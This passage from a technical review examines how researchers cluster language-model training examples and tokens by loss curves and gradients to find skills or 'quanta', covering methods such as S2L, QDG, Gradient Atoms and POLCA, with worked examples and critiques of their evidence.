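However, Chen and colleagues had to know which skill each training puzzle belonged to in order to draw random mixtures of skills. K-means did not use these labels directly, but it clustered losses from runs whose training mixtures were based on them. Ten random mixtures give each skill a series of ten proportions that helps identify it, and the losses partly reveal that series. With ordinary text, researchers could vary the shares of books, code and web pages, but this would separate skills only to the extent that those sources require different skills. Kangaslahti and colleagues, who clustered loss trajectories on English text, found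 only a relatively simple skill, continuing nouns that span several tokens.

It is also unclear how much the varied mixtures contributed to the 61%, because Chen and colleagues report no score for a single run or for ten runs with the same mixture.

### Clusters as a way to choose training data

Loss curves can also help select a small but varied training set. In *SmallToLarge (S2L)*, Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2024) used them to choose a fraction of the available examples for fine-tuning language models, which means training pretrained models further on specialised data. They reasoned that examples with similar loss curves teach a model much the same thing, so a few from each group should be enough. To save computation, they recorded the curves on a small model and used the selected examples to train larger ones.

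Yang and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter Pythia model on MathInstruct, a collection of 262,040 mathematics problems from 13 sources. Each example is a problem with its worked answer. They recorded each example's loss over the full answer every 500 steps, giving about 12 losses per curve, and grouped the curves into 100 clusters using k-means with Euclidean distance.

They then drew equal numbers of examples from the clusters, starting with the smallest. For a training set of 30,000, each of the 100 clusters would supply 300 examples. If the smallest has only 40, all 40 are included, and the other 99 clusters supply the remaining 29,960. The procedure therefore gives extra weight to examples with unusual curves.

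A 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on the 30,000 selected examples did better across six tests than one trained on the full collection for the same number of steps. The selection also suited Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters:

| Training data for Phi-2 | Average on three in-domain tests | Average on three out-of-domain tests |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 random examples | 52.9% | 54.1% |
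| 50,000 examples chosen by loss curve | 55.8% | 57.3% |
| All 262,040 examples | 55.1% | 57.7% |

The loss curves carry useful information about the examples. To argue that the clusters correspond to skills, Yang and colleagues measured the share of each cluster that belonged to its most common topic. Most clusters consisted largely of one topic, and the clusters were purer than those based on the embeddings of a fully fine-tuned Phi-2. But they clustered each source in MathInstruct separately, and sources can differ in topic and format, which would make the clusters purer regardless of the curves. Measuring the purity of random groups of the same sizes, drawn within each source, would show how much of the purity comes from separating the sources.

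*Data Selection for Fine-tuning Vision Language Models via Cross Modal Alignment Trajectories* (October 2025) extends the approach to models that take images as well as text. It tracks how the model's attention links the image to the text during training, rather than tracking loss. For most clusters, the curves from a 2-billion-parameter model were within 0.25 of those from the 7-billion-parameter model the data was meant for. That supports using a small model as a stand-in, provided that the curves of different clusters are much further apart than 0.25.

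### Do similar curves imply similar gradients?

Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that examples with similar loss curves have similar gradients. This would be an important link between an example's curve and particular weights. For examples *i* and *j*, the claimed bound is

‖*g*<sub>i</sub> − *g*<sub>j</sub>‖ ≤ (2ε′ + 2*CD*²) / *d*

Here ε′ is the gap between the two loss curves, with an allowance for differences between the small and the large model. *C* bounds the curvature of the loss, *D* bounds how far fine-tuning moves the weights, and *d* is the minimum distance between two sets of weights reached during fine-tuning.

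The proof compares the two examples' losses at those two sets of weights, which bounds the dot product of the gradient difference with the change in weights. The last step divides this bound by the length of the change and treats the result as a bound on the whole gradient difference. But the result bounds only the component of the gradient difference in the direction of the change, and the other components can be any size.

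Two examples can have identical loss curves even when training on one does nothing for the other. For example, a model might have two weights, *u* and *v*, that both start at 0, with a loss of 1 − *u* on one example and 1 − *v* on the other. Gradient descent on the two together raises *u* and *v* equally, so both losses fall along the same line. The gap between the curves and the curvature are both zero, so the claimed bound is zero. (The theorem formally requires some curvature, but adding a small amount barely changes the numbers.) Yet the gradients are (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which are at right angles, so training on either example alone would leave the loss on the other unchanged.

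The two examples behave like unrelated skills that are equally common and easy. Their loss curves are identical, so no clustering algorithm could separate them, whatever scale or distance measure it used. Yang and colleagues' selection method may still work well, since its benchmark results don't depend on the proof.

### Comparing curves with known examples

Researchers can also interpret a curve by comparing it with the curves of examples whose properties they already know. In *Metadata Archaeology*, Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues (2022) did this for image classifiers, using sets of 250 images called probes. The images in each probe shared a known property. One probe contained typical images of their class, and another contained atypical ones. Others contained images with added visual noise or images with random labels. The classifier trained on the probes along with the rest of the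 data.

For any other image, Siddiqui and colleagues recorded its loss after each pass through the training data and found the 20 probe images with loss curves nearest to its own. If 14 of the 20 came from the set with random labels, the method gave the image a 70% probability of being mislabelled.

Siddiqui and colleagues knew the correct category of each probe image, so they could test the method on another 250 images per category. It identified the category correctly about 82% of the time for the four categories that were easiest to separate, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy was about 78%, compared with 17% for guessing, when they added images with random labels and images from outside the dataset, two categories whose loss curves overlapped. They acknowledge that the method can't tell categories apart when their curves are alike.

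These categories describe how clean or unusual an image is, rather than which ability it requires. A researcher could use the same procedure to look for skills in a language model, with 250 closing brackets as one probe and 250 names of months as another. The researcher could use these known examples to measure errors, which is hard with unlabelled clusters, but would find only skills that somebody had thought of.

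### Telling a skill from an artefact

K-means returns the requested number of groups even if the data contain no distinct groups. If learning times are spread evenly over 10,000 steps and a researcher asks for five clusters, each cluster will cover roughly 2,000 steps. The five average curves will then fall one after another, as if five skills had emerged in turn.

Changing the number of clusters can show whether the groups are arbitrary slices. Examples that belong together should mostly stay together when the count goes from five to seven, whereas the boundaries between arbitrary slices will move. Yang and colleagues tried 50, 100 and 200 clusters, and the selected data worked about equally well each time. They also got similar results when they recorded the loss curves on other small models. But selecting evenly across clusters could work equally well with quite different groups, so these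 results don't show that the same examples stayed together.

Retraining with a new random seed tests whether a cluster reflects noise in one run. Because the numbers assigned to clusters are arbitrary, the comparison should count how many pairs of examples that shared a cluster in the first run also share one in the second. Chang and colleagues found that the loss curves of single tokens are similar across seeds, so many clusters would probably pass this test. Clusters that reflect only word frequency would also pass, since the words are equally common in every run.

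Token frequency needs a separate control. Researchers can cluster only tokens that are about equally common, or group tokens by frequency alone and check whether those groups look as coherent as the clusters. In Chen and colleagues' test, each skill's frequency varied from run to run and was part of the signal that k-means used, so the 61% doesn't measure how well clustering works when frequency is held constant.

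To test whether timing matters, a researcher can shuffle the losses in each curve, using a different random order for each example, and cluster the curves again. Each curve keeps its average, highest and lowest loss but loses its timing. Using the same order for every curve would leave all the Euclidean distances unchanged, so it would not affect k-means. If the clusters of shuffled curves match the labels as well as the original clusters did, the original clusters reflect difficulty rather than when the model learned something.

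With only four losses per example, Yang and colleagues got better training data when the four came from neighbouring checkpoints, at any stage of training, than when they were spread over the whole run. This result is hard to reconcile with an account based on timing, because neighbouring checkpoints cover only a short stretch of training and so show little about the order in which a model learns things.

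Testing cluster labels on held-out examples helps catch labels that sound right but don't fit. A researcher assigns each held-out example to the nearest cluster, and someone who hasn't seen the cluster's original members checks whether its label fits the example. Of the three studies, only the one by Siddiqui and colleagues measured how well its groups worked on new examples.

| Check | Chen and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Siddiqui and colleagues |
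|---|---|---|---|
| Other seeds | No, all ten runs went into one clustering | No, but tried other small models | Three runs, for practical uses of the method |
| Held-out examples | Unseen puzzles, but no new ones after clustering | No | Yes |
| Time-shuffled curves | No | No | No |
| Frequency-matched controls | No | No | No |
| Other cluster counts | No, always five | Yes, judged by the trained model's accuracy | Not applicable |

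A more direct check is to train on part of a cluster and see whether the loss falls on the rest. Chen and colleagues define a skill as a behaviour with a set of examples where training on some lowers the loss on the others. Even a random set of examples can meet this definition, so they also measure whether training on one group helps with another. For instruction types in Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses, they found 97.4% of the possible links between groups. Sampling evenly across the types lowered the loss by only 0.007 compared with random sampling, so these groups were barely more useful than a random split.

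People had defined those groups, and none of the three studies ran such a test on clusters of loss curves. To run one, researchers would train on half of a cluster and check whether the loss falls further on the other half than on equally common examples from outside the cluster. In the two-weight model, this test would separate the examples, because training on the first alone would leave the loss on the second at exactly 1.

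## Grouping tokens by gradient: the search for quanta

In the two-weight model, the two examples have identical loss curves but perpendicular gradients, so comparing gradients can separate examples that loss curves can't. Michaud and colleagues grouped tokens by gradient to look for quanta, their proposed indivisible units of learning, each of which might retrieve a fact or carry out an algorithm. The name alludes to Max Planck's discrete units of energy. They introduced quanta to explain how a model's mean loss can follow a smooth power law while particular abilities appear suddenly.

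### From a list of skills to a power law

Their Quantization Hypothesis has three parts:

1. Many prediction problems break down into a countable set of quanta. A model either has or hasn't learned each one, and its loss depends on which ones it has learned.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first. A larger model, or one with more data, gets further down the same list.
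3. The frequencies with which predictions rely on the quanta follow a power law.

To derive the loss, suppose that each token depends on exactly one quantum, and that the *k*-th most used quantum serves a fraction

*p*<sub>k</sub> = *k*<sup>−(α+1)</sup> / ζ(α+1)

of all tokens. This is a Zipf distribution, the same kind of steeply falling curve that describes how often words occur. The zeta function ζ(α+1) is the sum of *k*<sup>−(α+1)</sup> over all *k*, so dividing by it makes the fractions add up to 1. Suppose also that a token's loss is *b* before the model learns its quantum and *a* afterwards. Once the model has learned the first *n* quanta, the mean loss is

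*L*<sub>n</sub> = *a* + (*b* − *a*) Σ<sub>k>n</sub> *p*<sub>k</sub>

The loss above the floor *a* is therefore proportional to the share of tokens whose quantum is still missing. Replacing the sum with an integral gives

*L*<sub>n</sub> − *a* ≈ (*b* − *a*) *n*<sup>−α</sup> / (α ζ(α+1))

which is a power law in the number of quanta learned.

For the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083, so doubling the number of quanta leaves 2<sup>−0.083</sup>, or 94%, of the reducible loss. Halving the reducible loss takes about 4,200 times as many quanta. A model that had learned the first 1,000 quanta would still have about 54% of its reducible loss, and the thousandth quantum would help with about one token in 22,000.

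If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, the number learned is proportional to the size of the model, and the loss falls with size at the same exponent, α. If a model must see a fixed number of examples, τ, to learn each quantum, then the last one it learns from a dataset of *D* examples is the one with *D p*<sub>n</sub> = τ, so *n* grows as *D*<sup>1/(α+1)</sup> and the loss falls with exponent α/(α+1). The exponent for training steps is the same if a quantum half as common takes twice as long to learn.

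In Michaud and colleagues' theory, model size and data each set a separate limit, though they acknowledge that real models can compensate for less of one with more of the other. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the theory with a single formula in which model size and the amount of unique text jointly determine how many quanta a model learns. In this version, repeated passes over the same text add no new rare skills.

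### A task made of separate skills

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial task called multitask sparse parity. Each input has 500 control bits and 100 task bits. Exactly one control bit is on, and its position determines which of the 500 subtasks the network must solve. Each subtask has its own fixed set of three task bits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of them are on and 0 otherwise. The network must learn from examples which three bits each subtask uses.

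They set α to 0.4, so the frequency of a subtask falls as a power of its rank, with exponent 1.4. The most common subtask makes up about 35% of the inputs, and the rarest about one in 17,000, or roughly one example in each training batch of 20,000.

On each subtask, the loss of a network with one hidden layer plateaued and then dropped abruptly. The network mostly learned common subtasks first. Because the drops happened at different times, the mean loss fell smoothly, roughly as a power law. The network could also solve more subtasks when it was wider or had more data, with a fairly sharp threshold for each subtask.

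The exponents did not all match the theory. The loss fell as a power of training steps, with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29. Rare subtasks took less time to learn than expected, with learning time growing as *p*<sup>−0.81</sup> rather than *p*<sup>−1</sup>. Using 0.81 in the derivation raises the predicted exponent only to 0.35, which explains part of the gap.

The experiment shows that a power law can arise from many sudden improvements. It is weaker evidence about language, because parity makes sudden improvement almost inevitable. Any two of the three bits give no information about the answer, so a network that has found only two of the positions can do no better than guess. In language, partly learning a skill often helps. A model that has picked up some of the rules for English plurals will get some plurals right.

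### One quantum or several

The token losses of language models look less tidy. Michaud and colleagues evaluated seven Pythia models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters, on about 10 million tokens of held-out text. The mean loss of the six smaller models followed a power law, but the largest model departed from it and was left out of the fit. If every token depended on one quantum, and all tokens had the same loss before their quantum was learned and the same lower loss afterward, token losses would cluster around two values. They clustered near zero but had no second peak, and most of the mean loss came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits.

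Michaud and colleagues respond by dropping the assumption of one quantum per token. They borrow two terms from genetics, where a single gene causes a monogenic trait such as cystic fibrosis and many genes influence a polygenic one. A monogenic token depends on one quantum, so its loss should drop once. The loss on a polygenic token should drop a little each time the model learns another relevant quantum. They find some tokens with a single sharp drop, but on most tokens the loss fell at several model sizes.

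These curves run over model size, whereas the million trajectories that Wang and colleagues published run over training time. Each curve has at most seven points, and each model is on average 2.6 times as large as the one before, so an improvement spread over a doubling in size can look like a jump. Each point also comes from a separately trained model. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that some sharp drops could be noise, which training several models of each size would reveal.

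The idea of polygenic tokens makes the hypothesis hard to refute. Enough small steps can add up to any gradual decline, so both kinds of loss curve fit the hypothesis if sudden drops are classed as monogenic and slow ones as polygenic. To test it, researchers need a way to identify quanta that doesn't depend on the shape of the loss curve.

### Quanta Discovery from Gradients

Michaud and colleagues' method for this is Quanta Discovery from Gradients, or QDG. It treats similar gradients as a sign of a shared module, and has five steps:

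1. For each token, compute the gradient of its loss with respect to the weights in the attention and MLP layers. (MLP layers are the parts of the network that process each position separately.)
2. Divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction matters.
3. Take the dot product of every pair, which gives the cosine *c* of the angle between them.
4. Convert each cosine to an angular similarity, 1 − arccos(*c*)/π, which runs from 0 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones.
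5. Apply spectral clustering to the table of similarities.

A cosine of 0.5 becomes an angular similarity of 0.67, and a cosine of zero becomes 0.5. Tokens with unrelated gradients therefore still have a sizeable similarity in the table, and the clustering algorithm has to find groups despite this high baseline.

They applied QDG to the smallest Pythia model, using 10,000 tokens that the model predicted with a probability above 90% (a loss below 0.1 nats). They reasoned that grouping tokens by mechanism requires the model to already have a mechanism for predicting them, and that easy tokens are more likely to be monogenic. They asked for 400 clusters, or 25 tokens per cluster on average. Computing the similarities took a few hours on one GPU.

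Many but not all clusters had a recognisable theme. In one, the model continued a numbered sequence, so the correct tokens were different numbers but the rule was the same. Michaud and colleagues also tried QDG on a 33-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. One cluster contained "time" after "Once upon a", another contained commas after opening phrases such as "One day", and a third involved choosing a noun that had appeared earlier in the story. Later researchers have extracted circuits from clusters of this kind.

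In early trials, QDG had trouble grouping tokens that a model can predict by copying an earlier sequence, as induction heads do. Michaud and colleagues removed many of these tokens before clustering, partly for that reason and partly because they are so common. A method for finding mechanisms ought to group these tokens easily, since they share a well-documented one.

### How much comes from the output token?

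Most clusters consist of predictions of the same token. Michaud and colleagues inspected the clusters by hand and concluded that the tokens in each were usually also predicted for the same reason. They left out the gradients of the embedding and the readout because these might mostly reflect the input and output tokens. But the correct token also influences the gradients of every other layer.

To see why, let *h* be the vector that enters the readout and *u*<sub>v</sub> the readout's vector for token *v*, so that the token's score is their dot product. For a correct token *y* with probability *p*<sub>y</sub>, the gradient of the loss with respect to *h* is

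−(1 − *p*<sub>y</sub>)(*u*<sub>y</sub> − *ū*)

where *ū* is the average of the other tokens' readout vectors, weighted by their probabilities. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, starts from this error signal and passes it down through the network. Two predictions of "time" therefore begin with the same *u*<sub>y</sub>, however the model arrived at them. Normalising removes the factor (1 − *p*<sub>y</sub>) but keeps the direction.

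The effect is easiest to calculate for the output weights of the last MLP layer, where the cosine between two gradients is the product of the cosine between the error signals and the cosine between the activations that feed those weights. Suppose the activations for two tokens have a cosine of 0.5. If the tokens have the same correct output and their error signals have a cosine of 0.9, the gradients have a cosine of 0.45. If the correct outputs differ and the error signals have a cosine of 0.1, the gradient cosine is only 0.05. Judged by their gradients, only the first pair looks related, even though the activations are equally similar in both cases.

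This could explain why QDG had trouble with copying, since a copied token can be any token. The number-sequence cluster is better evidence of a shared mechanism because its outputs differ, although the readout vectors for numbers may be similar.

A fairer test would compare only predictions of the same token, to see whether gradients separate those made for different reasons. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) took a related precaution in *The Loss Kernel*. When they built a map of similar images, they removed the links between images with the same label, because a shared label could create spurious correlations.

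### Do the cluster sizes fit?

The hypothesis also predicts how cluster size should fall with rank. If the loss falls with model size as a power law with an exponent of 0.083, the frequencies of the quanta should fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of 1.083. A log-log plot of cluster size against rank should then have a slope of about −1.08. Michaud and colleagues didn't know the right number of clusters, so they tried many and measured the slope along the outer edge of the resulting curves. They found a slope of −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000.

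They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the measurement is compatible with the prediction but also with very different ones. Slopes from −1.04 to −1.44 correspond to values of α from 0.04 to 0.44. Doubling the number of quanta leaves 97% of the reducible loss if α is 0.04, and 74% if it is 0.44.

Two checks in their appendix make the agreement less convincing. They ran QDG on multitask sparse parity, where the true slope was −1.4, and measured about −1.1. If the method had flattened the Pythia slope by the same amount, the true value would be about −1.5, well outside the predicted range. They also simulated gradients as random points scattered around a centre for each skill. With many dimensions and a lot of noise, the simulation produced a sag and a steep final drop like those in the Pythia curves. Much of the curves' shape may therefore be due to noise.

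The sample is also small for measuring rare quanta. Under the predicted distribution, 10,000 representative tokens would include about 5 that rely on the hundredth quantum and, on average, fewer than one that relies on the thousandth. The tokens also weren't representative, because Michaud and colleagues chose ones that a very small model already predicted well. The slope they measured is therefore weak evidence about the rare quanta that larger models would learn next.

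### Letting one example belong to several groups

Spectral clustering puts each token in exactly one group, which suits monogenic tokens, but most tokens are polygenic. Newer methods instead represent each gradient as a mixture of a few shared directions.

Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, did this for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model fine-tuned on 5,000 instructions and responses. Rosser computed one gradient per response, rather than per token, using only the 2.2 million weights that the fine-tuning adjusted. Rosser then compressed each gradient to 6,800 numbers and rescaled it so that the directions in which the loss curves most sharply wouldn't dominate. Finally, Rosser used an algorithm to look for 500 directions, or atoms, that could be combined a few at a time to approximate each gradient.

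The clearest atoms corresponded to short factual answers, grammar corrections, yes-or-no questions, arithmetic and sorting items into categories. Rosser defines an atom's coherence as the average cosine similarity between the original gradients of the 20 examples that use it most. Only 43 of the 500 atoms scored above 0.1, and only 5 scored above 0.5. Rosser regards most of the rest as noise or overly broad mixtures.

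To test whether the atoms affected behaviour, Rosser also moved the model's weights along five of them. Moving along one atom raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%, and moving the other way reduced it to zero. That atom had a coherence of 0.103, while the atom for yes-or-no answers had a coherence of 0.647 but raised that behaviour by only 12 percentage points. So the similarity of a group's gradients was a poor guide to how strongly its shared direction controlled the behaviour. The large increase in bulleted lists is stronger evidence than the decreases, since any sufficiently damaging change to the weights can stop a model from following a format.

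Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, look for similar directions but use the gradient of the distance between a model's output for one example and its output for another, randomly chosen example. In toy networks with known parts, their method recovered those parts almost perfectly. In a network trained to square five numbers, moving the weights along one recovered direction mostly changed one of the five outputs.

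They then split one attention layer of an 8-million-parameter TinyStories model into 100 directions. Most seemed interpretable, but the reconstructed gradients had a 40% error. One direction mainly affected the prediction of "you" after "Thank", so this group again has a single output token.

To avoid relying on the gradient at a single point, Adam and colleagues make many small random changes to the weights, favouring those that keep the overall loss low, and record whether the losses on two examples rise and fall together. For very small changes with covariance matrix Σ, the covariance between the two losses is approximately *g*<sub>A</sub>ᵀΣ*g*<sub>B</sub>, a weighted version of the dot product that QDG uses. For larger changes, the covariance also reflects the curvature of the losses.

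In a small transformer trained on both addition and division modulo 97, the method separated the two operations almost completely. Adam and colleagues had given each operation its own input symbols to encourage separate mechanisms. Separate symbols make the test easier, because changing the weights for one set affects only one operation, even if later layers handle both the same way.

### Adding dates to the groups

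Researchers would have to run QDG at every checkpoint to date the groups it finds. The 0.1-nat filter would select different tokens each time and hardly any at the start, so they would need a fixed set that included tokens the model hadn't yet learned. They would also have to match the clusters at one checkpoint with those at the next.

The meaning of a gradient also changes during training. Before a model has learned a token, the gradient mostly shows which weight changes would begin to reduce the token's loss. Once the model predicts the token with 95% confidence, the gradient shows how to reduce the remaining error. Two tokens could therefore have similar gradients early in training, because the model hasn't yet learned how common either one is, and unrelated gradients later. Researchers would have to distinguish the emergence of a new mechanism from a change in what the model still has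 to learn.

Computing time is less of an obstacle for small models. At three hours per checkpoint, 143 checkpoints of the smallest Pythia would take about 430 GPU-hours. Random projection can reduce storage by replacing each gradient with a much shorter list of random combinations of its entries, which approximately preserves dot products. For 10,000 tokens, gradients with 19 million entries occupy about 760 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and projecting each gradient to 8,000 entries reduces this to 320 megabytes. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses this method to cluster training examples.

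Adam and colleagues applied their own method to successive checkpoints of an image classifier. At first the map had no coherent structure. Broad groups such as animals and objects separated early, dogs formed their own cluster later, and finer divisions followed. The maps show when groups became distinct, but not the mechanism behind any of them.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, built dates into the grouping itself. They trained a three-layer transformer on 300 numbers to turn digits into English words, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". For every word, layer and interval between checkpoints, they calculated what they call its priority:

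priority ≈ η (*g*<sub>word</sub> · *g*<sub>train</sub>)

Here *g*<sub>word</sub> is the gradient of the loss on that word, *g*<sub>train</sub> is the average gradient over the training data, and η is the total learning rate over the interval. The priority estimates how much the weight changes in that layer reduced the loss on that word. Adding up the priorities gives an approximate loss curve for each word, split by layer.

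They then looked for groups of words whose priorities rose and fell together. Each group has a list of members and a curve showing when its members benefited, and a word can belong to several groups. The procedure found 13 groups. Three gained nearly all their priority before the first saved checkpoint, and the others gained theirs between roughly steps 250 and 1,500. The procedure did not force the curves to be abrupt, although it did require each word to be either in or out of each group.

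Minniti and colleagues used these groups to build a simplified model with 36% as many parameters as the transformer. The simplified model chose the same next word as the transformer 84.7% of the time. They also report that the average of the groups' cumulative curves has a correlation of 0.991 with the fall in loss on held-out numbers. This high correlation is less impressive because priority is defined as an estimate of the fall in loss.

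Priority also discards some of the information in the gradients. In the two-weight model, the average gradient is (−0.5, −0.5), so both examples have a priority of 0.5η at every step. If the two weights were in the same layer, this method couldn't separate the examples, even though their gradients are at right angles. Kangaslahti and colleagues keep more of that information by following each token's loss along several directions in weight space.

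### Are the units independent, local and discrete?

Michaud and colleagues treated quanta as independent and learned in order of frequency, but suggested that a hierarchy might be more realistic. Liu and colleagues make the same criticism, and add that quanta found by clustering often don't correspond to interpretable skills.

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small networks on four parity subtasks of 4 bits each, plus a compound task that required the parity of all 16 bits. With equal amounts of all five tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the compound task within 2 billion examples, but none of 40 did when trained on the compound task alone. Frequency alone can't explain this dependence on the subtasks, because the compound task was harder to learn when it was five times as common.

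Minniti and colleagues therefore propose that the next quantum a model learns is the one with the highest ratio of frequency to difficulty, rather than the most frequent one. Difficulty depends on what the model already knows. They tested this on parity tasks in which "child" tasks build on "parent" tasks. When the model saw child tasks 1.1 times as often as their parents, it learned the parents first. At 5 times as often, it learned most of the children first, apparently directly rather than through the parents. The order of learning, and perhaps the set of mechanisms learned, thus depends on how often each task appears in the data as well as on the tasks themselves.

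The assumption that each skill has its own place in the network also has problems. In another experiment, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark removed as many neurons as they could while keeping one compound parity skill recoverable. A little retraining often partly recovered an unrelated skill as well, though how often depended on the random seed. They also removed components from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and retrained it on Python code. Removing components at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least relevant to Python.

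This doesn't rule out quanta. A skill can be spread over thousands of neurons and still correspond to one direction in weight space. The cosine between two gradients doesn't depend on how many neurons are involved. But if unrelated skills rely on overlapping directions, their gradients will overlap too, and clustering may merge them.

Discreteness is the most disputed assumption, and Michaud and colleagues themselves call it probably their riskiest. One rival account explains sudden drops through the dynamics of training, without indivisible units. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) and *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) describe networks in which the strength of a skill is the product of weights in successive layers. When both weights are small, each slows the growth of the other. A simple version of the resulting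 equation is

d*s*/d*t* = *r s*(1 − *s*)

where *s* is the skill's strength, from 0 to 1, and *r* increases with how common the skill is. Starting from 0.001, the strength takes 4.7/*r* units of time to reach 0.1 and another 4.4/*r* to reach 0.9. The result looks like a plateau followed by a jump, although the skill has been growing continuously. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) likewise describes internal features that build up gradually before a model suddenly masters a task.

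If one skill is a tenth as common as another and *r* is proportional to frequency, the equation implies that the rarer skill's plateau and rise each last ten times as long. Researchers could test this by checking whether late drops in loss are slower than early ones, roughly in proportion to their learning times.

*The Semantic Landscape Paradigm for Neural Networks* (Gokhale, 2023) instead describes training as moving a network from one complete algorithm to another. Changes can still be sudden, because training may take a long time to get past a barrier between algorithms. But the network doesn't accumulate parts from a fixed list, so a jump could change how it handles many unrelated tokens at once.

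Measured exponents don't clearly favour any one theory. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quanta model usually predicts too slow a fall in loss over training steps. It proposes the Domino model instead, in which networks learn skills one after another and the exponents for steps and model size are equal. On multitask sparse parity, the Domino model would predict an exponent of 0.4 for steps, closer to the measured 0.45 than the quanta model's 0.29. For Pythia, both models predict too fast a fall, with exponents of 0.077 for the quanta model and 0.083 for the Domino model, whereas Michaud and colleagues measured between 0.037 and 0.06.

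Some networks seem to learn some skills in jumps and others gradually. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) follows transformers as they learn to solve algebra problems from examples in the prompt. The stages of learning came in the same order across random seeds. The models quickly learned where equals signs and commas go, and soon afterwards that combining two elements of a group gives another element of that group. Later mechanisms emerged more gradually. A reproducible order of learning therefore does not show that every skill appears in a jump.

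A plateau whose height researchers could predict in advance would be stronger evidence for discrete parts. Minniti and colleagues found one in a parity task with two components. The answer is 0 only if both components equal 1, and each component equals 1 half of the time. A network that can compute only one component can determine the answer when that component is 0, but can do no better than chance when it is 1. Its average loss should therefore be half a bit. In one of their examples, the loss dropped to almost exactly that level and stayed there until the network learned the other component, when it fell to near zero. For ordinary text, nobody yet knows the components of a prediction well enough to calculate where such a plateau should be, and Minniti and colleagues have not tested their theory on natural language.

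## Splitting each token's loss by direction in weight space: POLCA

If a prediction depends on several skills, its loss curve mixes the effects of all of them. Kangaslahti and colleagues try to separate these effects with Projection-Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA). It splits every change in a token's loss into parts, one for each of a few dozen directions in which the weights moved, and tracks each part through training. Each token then has one curve per direction and can belong to a different group in each. This suits polygenic tokens, which clustering by whole loss curves can put in only one group.

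### Dividing a fall in loss among the weights

POLCA builds on Loss Change Allocation (LCA), which Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *LCA*. When an optimiser takes a small step, the change in loss is approximately the gradient times the movement, added up over all the weights:

change in loss ≈ Σ<sub>i</sub> *g*<sub>i</sub> Δθ<sub>i</sub>

LCA assigns each weight its own term in the sum. Suppose a model has two weights, the gradient is (−3, 1) and the step is (0.1, −0.2). The first weight's term is −3 × 0.1 = −0.3 and the second's is 1 × −0.2 = −0.2, so the loss falls by 0.5 and both weights contribute to the drop.

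This formula uses the slope at the start of the step, so its estimate can be badly wrong. If the loss is ½*w*² and *w* moves from −1 to 1, the slope at the start is −1 and the formula gives a fall of 2, although the loss is the same at both ends. The formula gives another fall of 2 when *w* moves back. A weight that bounces across a valley therefore appears to reduce the loss at every step.

Lan and colleagues correct for this by also measuring the gradient halfway through the step and at its end, and they shorten the intervals further if necessary. In tests on small image classifiers, the uncorrected formula overestimated the fall in loss over whole training runs by 75% to 4,250%, while the corrected version was within 0.3% of the true change.

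They also found that learning is noisy at the level of individual weights. In an average step, only 50% to 58% of the weights that affected the loss reduced it, and a typical weight alternated between reducing and increasing it.

### The same step on different axes

Kangaslahti and colleagues divide the change in loss among directions that can involve every weight at once. The total doesn't depend on which perpendicular axes they use, but the shares do. Here is the same step on the original axes and on axes rotated by 45 degrees:

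| Axis | Slope along it | Movement along it | Share of the change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | −3 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Second weight | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| (1, 1)/√2 | −1.41 | −0.07 | +0.1 |
| (−1, 1)/√2 | 2.83 | −0.21 | −0.6 |

Each pair of shares adds up to −0.5. On the original axes, both movements lowered the loss, while on the rotated axes one lowered it and the other raised it. Both accounts are correct, so a claim that movement in some direction lowered the loss by 0.6 holds only for a particular set of axes.

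The choice of axes can also determine whether POLCA separates two skills. In the earlier two-weight model, one example's loss is 1 − *u*, the other's is 1 − *v*, and training raises *u* and *v* equally. On the original axes, each example's loss falls only along its own weight, so POLCA separates them. On the rotated axes, all the movement is along (1, 1)/√2, where the two examples have identical loss curves, so POLCA would merge two unrelated skills.

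Kangaslahti and colleagues use the directions in which the average loss curves most sharply. They expect examples to disagree most about such directions, so that each may mark a boundary between different predictions. They build the list as training proceeds:

1. At a checkpoint, estimate the Hessian of the average loss from about a thousand training examples.
2. Find its sharpest direction at right angles to all the directions already on the list, and add it.
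3. Repeat at later checkpoints.
4. At the end, discard any direction along which the average loss rose over the whole run.

Their small addition model has 9.5 million weights, and they chose 50 directions for it. They justify using so few partly by citing *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018), which reports that the gradients of image classifiers soon lie mostly within a few of the sharpest directions, about as many as there are classes.

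### From curvature to projected loss

Because these directions are sharply curved, POLCA adds a second-order term. For a token *x* and a direction *b* of length 1, its share of the change between two checkpoints is

POLCA(*x*, *b*) = (*g*<sub>x</sub> · *b*)(Δθ · *b*) + ½ λ<sub>x</sub> (Δθ · *b*)²

Here *g*<sub>x</sub> is the gradient of the token's loss, Δθ is the change in the weights, and λ<sub>x</sub> is the curvature of the token's loss along *b*. If the slope along *b* is −1, the curvature is 4 and the weights move 0.1 along *b*, then the first term is −0.1, the second is 0.02, and the share is −0.08.

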